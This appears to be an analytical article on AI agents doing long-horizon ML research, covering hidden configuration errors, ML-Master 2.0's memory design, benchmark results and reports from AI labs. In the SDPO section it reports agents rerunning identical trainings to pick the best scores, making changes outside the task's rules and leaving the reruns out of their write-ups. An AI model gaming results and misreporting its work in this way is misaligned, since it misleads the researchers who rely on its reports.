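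### Settings that change without an error

A run's resolved configuration is the set of values it uses after all overrides. When someone changes a default, the change affects every run that doesn't override it, including experiments that person doesn't know about, without changing those experiments' own files.

Some settings aren't in any file. For example, the batch size, which is the number of examples a model processes between updates, is often the number per processor times the number of processors. A job that gets 16 processors instead of 32 would then train with half the batch size, even though its files are identical.

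Ordinary software has hidden defaults too, but a wrong one usually produces output that somebody can recognise as wrong. A badly configured training run can produce a working model that scores 71% when it could have scored 72%. Nobody knows beforehand what the score should be, so 71% doesn't look like an error.

Random variation makes such errors harder to confirm. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds end with different scores. If σ is the standard deviation between such runs, an engineer needs about 16(σ/δ)² runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the final loss (a measure of the model's error) has a standard deviation of 0.01. Detecting a difference of 0.02 then takes about 4 runs of each version, and detecting 0.005 takes about 64. At $1,000 a run, the second check costs about $128,000, even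 if an agent remembers the whole project perfectly.

### One changed default and 200 runs

Suppose a team trains 200 models for 60,000 steps each. The base configuration file sets the length of the cosine decay equal to the length of the run, so the learning rate reaches zero at the last step. Then a colleague planning longer runs changes the decay length to 100,000. At step t of a decay of length T, the learning rate is its peak × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)). A run of 60,000 steps now ends with the learning rate still at 35% of its peak, and the model is slightly worse. People copy the new base file into their own branches on different days, so results get worse gradually rather than all at once.

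Suppose 80 runs used the old decay length and 120 used the new one, which adds 0.02 to the loss. Final losses also vary with a standard deviation of about 0.05, because each run tests something else too. The difference between any two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, too large for a comparison of two runs to reliably show an effect of 0.02. But the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of only about 0.007, so anyone who groups the runs by decay length will probably see the problem.

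If each run logs a 50-token line every 60 steps, its log is 50,000 tokens long. The 200 logs total 10 million tokens, which would fill the window of Mirendil's Fern 0.1 and leave no room for the question. A window of 1 million tokens holds fewer than 20 logs along with the agent's instructions. If those runs all came after the change, they all have the same decay length, and nothing in the window shows that it changed. An agent reading the logs in batches would have to record the right number from each batch before knowing that it mattered.

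At 100 tokens per run, a table of all 200 runs takes only 20,000 tokens. If the table has a column for the decay length, the agent can find the cause by sorting the runs on that column. But people usually fill such tables with the settings they are varying on purpose. The decay length isn't in any experiment file here, so a table built from those files doesn't include it.

The agent may still recover the value. If the training loop logged the learning rate, a short script can extract the last value from each of the 200 logs. If each run's record identifies the version of the code, a script can rebuild all the resolved configurations and list every setting that differs between runs, even if the agent doesn't suspect the learning rate. In both cases the script reads the files, so the length of the context window hardly matters.

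New projects can therefore avoid this barrier by adding a few lines to the launch script that save the resolved configuration, the code version and the number of processors with every run. For old runs, a longer context window won't help if the branches are gone and nobody logged the learning rate.

### How ML-Master 2.0 chooses what to remember

An agent that runs its own experiments has to decide what to keep as it works. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, a system published in January 2026 that uses fixed rules to make this decision. It enters machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle and works on each for up to 24 hours.

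The system treats everything that happens during a contest as a sequence of events. Some come from the environment, such as the task description, an error message or a score, and the rest from the agent, such as a plan, a code change or a command. Before each action, the system rebuilds the model's context from this sequence.

When a contest begins, a language model writes a short description of the task, and the software compares its embedding with those of earlier tasks. The software copies in the lessons from every task whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. Zhu and colleagues built this collection of lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions. For a contest on diseases of apple leaves, the lessons included an image model to start from and ways to crop the training pictures.

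The agent then writes a first version of the code and fixes it until it runs. Next it proposes a research plan with several directions, each containing several concrete suggestions, and tries them in parallel. The work on one plan makes up a phase.

During a phase, the context includes the full text of everything up to the first working code, every plan so far, and all the code, errors and scores from the current phase. When the phase ends, a language model condenses all the phase's attempts into one note, and the software drops the originals from the context. The note might record that a certain feature lowers accuracy, or that one way of splitting the data leaks answers into the training set. In the apple contest, a note recorded that the decisive factor was a larger image model working on 384-by-384-pixel images. At the end of the contest, the model distils the whole history into lessons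 for future tasks and adds them to the collection.

To see how much text this saves, suppose the opening material takes 10,000 tokens, each plan and each note takes 1,000, and the raw work of each phase takes 40,000. Late in the tenth phase, a full history would be 420,000 tokens long, but ML-Master's context would be 69,000. Late in the fiftieth, the full history would be about 2.1 million tokens and ML-Master's context 149,000. ML-Master's context still grows, but by 2,000 tokens per phase instead of 41,000. On one real contest, Zhu and colleagues found that peak context length fell from over 200,000 tokens to about 70,000.

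A note can be wrong, and the evidence against it is no longer in the context. If the learning rate had also changed in the phase that tested the larger image model, the note would still attribute the gain to the larger model. Later phases, and possibly later contests, would build on that conclusion.

### What each layer of memory adds

MLE-bench grades agents on 75 past Kaggle contests by whether they would have won a medal. Zhu and colleagues ran ML-Master 2.0 three times and compared its results with published results for other systems.

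| System | Language model | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% | 19.6% |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro preview | 50.7% | 21.3% |
| Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% | 20.0% |
| FM Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| ML-Master, first version | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3% | 17.3% |

ML-Master 2.0 won the most medals but not the most golds. Its medal rate is nearly twice that of the first version, but both the language model and the memory changed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the memory contributed. Its lead was also brief, since *AI R&D Automation* gives a score of 64.4% for a system based on Gemini 3 in February 2026.

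Removing one layer at a time gives better evidence about the memory. Zhu and colleagues did this on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, running each version once.

| Version | Contests with a medal | Contests above the median human entry |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| No notes on finished phases, full history kept instead | 13 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| No lessons from earlier contests | 12 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
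| No record of the current work, and so no notes either | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |

The second row is the most informative about context windows because that version kept everything raw. It produced as many above-average entries as the full system but won three fewer medals, so the extra text didn't help and may have hurt. Each version was run only once, and the three-medal gap could be partly chance.

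The lessons from earlier contests accounted for four medals, which supports the idea that experience can carry over between projects. But Kaggle contests resemble one another. Each has a dataset, a metric and a standard format for answers, whereas one company's training framework may have little in common with another's. In the last row, the agent had no record of its current work, so it couldn't improve its code in response to errors. Any agent would do badly under that condition, so the row isn't a good measure of memory.

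ML-Master follows fixed rules for when to write a note and when to load one. Luo and colleagues, who trained small models to keep notes in files, left those decisions to the model. In the last quarter of training, the model saved something, retrieved it and used it in 20.9% of its attempts, up from 8.0% in the first quarter. These figures exclude the note the system required each time the context was replaced. Fixed rules may suit models that haven't learned when to use notes, but they can't adapt when a project needs a different kind of record.

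### Tests built from real ML projects

Kaggle contests give an agent data and a goal but no existing codebase. Several newer tests start from real ML projects. Their designers mostly give task sizes in hours or processor time, so the context each task needs has to be estimated.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | A contest description and its data | 24 hours in ML-Master's case, and over 200,000 tokens of history in one contest |
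| InnovatorBench | The codebase of a real paper without its key innovation | Over 11 hours to reach the best result |
| Prime Intellect's speedrun test | One training script | Repeated training of a 124-million-parameter model |
| OpenRSI Index | A real project to develop an open model | Up to 20,864 hours of H100 processor time per run |

According to PaperNotes' summary of *InnovatorBench*, the project keeps a skeleton that still runs, and an agent can ask for a hint in exchange for a lower score. Those hints could serve as a mild form of oracle context, since a model that does much better with them was missing an idea or a fact. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu and colleagues attribute the failures of Claude 4, GPT-5 and other models to impatience, poor resource management and overreliance on templates. They also found the models weaker at changing algorithms than at ordinary coding.

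Prime Intellect, an AI company, uses the NanoGPT speedrun, whose records were hard to compare in the earlier example. Agents receive the training script and try to reach a fixed loss in fewer steps. The contest's leaderboard had accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own check. An agent that used the leaderboard's figure would start with an error of 40 steps. The latest claimed record is 2,600, and most of the improvement comes from work on the optimizer. One script fits easily in any current window, so this is a test of ideas and experiments, with little searching. Prime Intellect has reported agents beating its human baseline in a large search over training configurations, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

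OpenRSI comes closest to the scale of work at a large lab. Its preview tasks include training a series of language models with up to 2.5 billion parameters, and it scores an agent against the human recipe the agent started from. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the largest task would cost about $42,000 per run, so few groups could repeat it often enough to average out the noise.

These tests score an agent on improving a result, and most of the records it has to follow are its own, from the past few hours or days. None of them tests whether an agent can explain why a set of other people's old runs got worse. Bansal and colleagues' one-line bugs in OLMo are closer to that problem, but they used small models and at most 10,000 lines of code. Researchers could build a small-scale version of the 200-run case by training tiny models and changing one default partway through. Some agents would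 get the raw logs, some a table with a column for that default, and some a table without it. Comparing their scores would help distinguish failures to read the records from failures caused by missing information.

### Rediscovering a known training method

Two research tests from 2026 allow a rough oracle-context comparison. In one, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access, and had never seen the SDPO paper.

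GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training and for changes outside the task's rules. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Knowing about the SDPO method was not enough for models to match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, and both had evidently memorised details of the paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but fell short of the original. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it fell short too. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

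Papers often leave out settings and small implementation choices that a method needs, so an agent given only the paper doesn't have full oracle context. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Since the method had worked for its inventors, the agent may have had a wrong setting or a bug that raised no error, but it couldn't have told from the results alone whether the problem was in its implementation or in the method. Also giving an agent the inventors' code and configuration files would show how much of the gap comes from such details.

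The agents' own records would also have misled a later reader. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. The best score from ten identical runs is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a method that does nothing can look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. An agent that later reads those write-ups will take the gain as real unless it also checks the logs, however long its context window is.

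### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent a more open-ended job: answering the central research questions of two unpublished papers. They then asked people who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about how to describe and control the personas of language models. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was trained on. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open harness called OpenClaw. It had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus processors for experiments.

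The agents handled the engineering, repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault for them, a bug in OpenClaw, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and the weak experiments, and one called a central conclusion “a huge leap” from a few failed attempts.

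Kirgis and colleagues attribute some of the problems to compaction. As the runs went on, the agents stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. The OpenClaw bug also forced the harness to reset the session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The study had no oracle-context condition, but its logs show what the agent had available when it went wrong.

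| Failure | What the agent had available | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers ran past the nine-page limit | An instruction from the start of a run of several days | Lost context |
| One agent stopped exploring after 5 hours, having planned about 42 | A plan only hours old | Weak judgement |
| Both answered serious criticism by adding caveats | New AI reviews that repeated the criticism each round | Weak judgement |
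| Both left more than half of the money for the model unspent | A budget they could check at any time, and often did | Weak judgement |
| Neither started again from scratch | Sub-agents with a clean context | Weak judgement, or too much influence from earlier work |

The rejections came mainly from failures in the lower rows. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents didn't address the substance of those objections. A longer context window might even have made the last problem worse. Some of the study's co-authors think the agents became locked in to their early conclusions, and a longer window would have kept those conclusions in context.

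A rerun of the second question supports the same conclusion. It used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which read the instructions from a file on every turn, so the agent couldn't lose them to compaction. The agent still ran experiments that were too small, and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, whereas the others had underspent.

Losing context can matter much more in other settings. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test from ARC, a family of abstract puzzles, whose official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually its older moves. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could go back to research logs and project files, which may be why the resets did less damage. The run with 14 resets got the lower grade, but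 the researchers saw no real difference in quality between the papers.

The evidence favours weak judgement as the main cause, though two research questions are too few to settle it. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also couldn't use Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Owen and Bye's test. Researchers could separate weak judgement from lost context directly by stopping a run just before a poor decision and giving a fresh agent a short, accurate brief with every relevant result. If the fresh agent made the same decision, lost context would not be the reason.

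### Evidence from companies that build models

Reports from working labs cover larger projects than these tests, but few of them isolate the effect of codebase size. The most controlled evidence comes from the smallest project. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, working 1.8 times as fast. The better model clearly helped with ML engineering there, but a single script needs little context.

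Mirendil says one researcher built its pretrained model, Mirendil-Base, in 3.5 months with agents writing almost all the code. Pretraining involves data processing, distributed training and long runs, so if the account is accurate, agents can now do most of the coding for a whole ML project. But a lone researcher has no colleagues with unwritten decisions that an agent needs to know, and code that is 3.5 months old has little history. The ten-year-old repositories in METR's first developer trial were harder in both respects. Mirendil sells AI research tools, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

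OpenAI uses agents on systems that have been growing for years. Its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug and optimise training systems and to run experiments, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also says Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about Sol doesn't mention this work.

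Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In one of its models of what this could mean for research, METR (2026) assumed that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI and that output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. This calculation also assumes that new lines are as good and as concise as old ones, which is doubtful when agents write them. Even so, agents could hardly have contributed on this scale if they could work only on projects that fit in a context window.

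METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at results instead of lines of code. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

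If large codebases and scattered records kept agents from doing useful work, AI should have accounted for little of that acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the assessment can't show how the agents handle scale. Anthropic's engineers may choose files for them, write better records than most teams do, or give them mainly tasks that software can check. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors.
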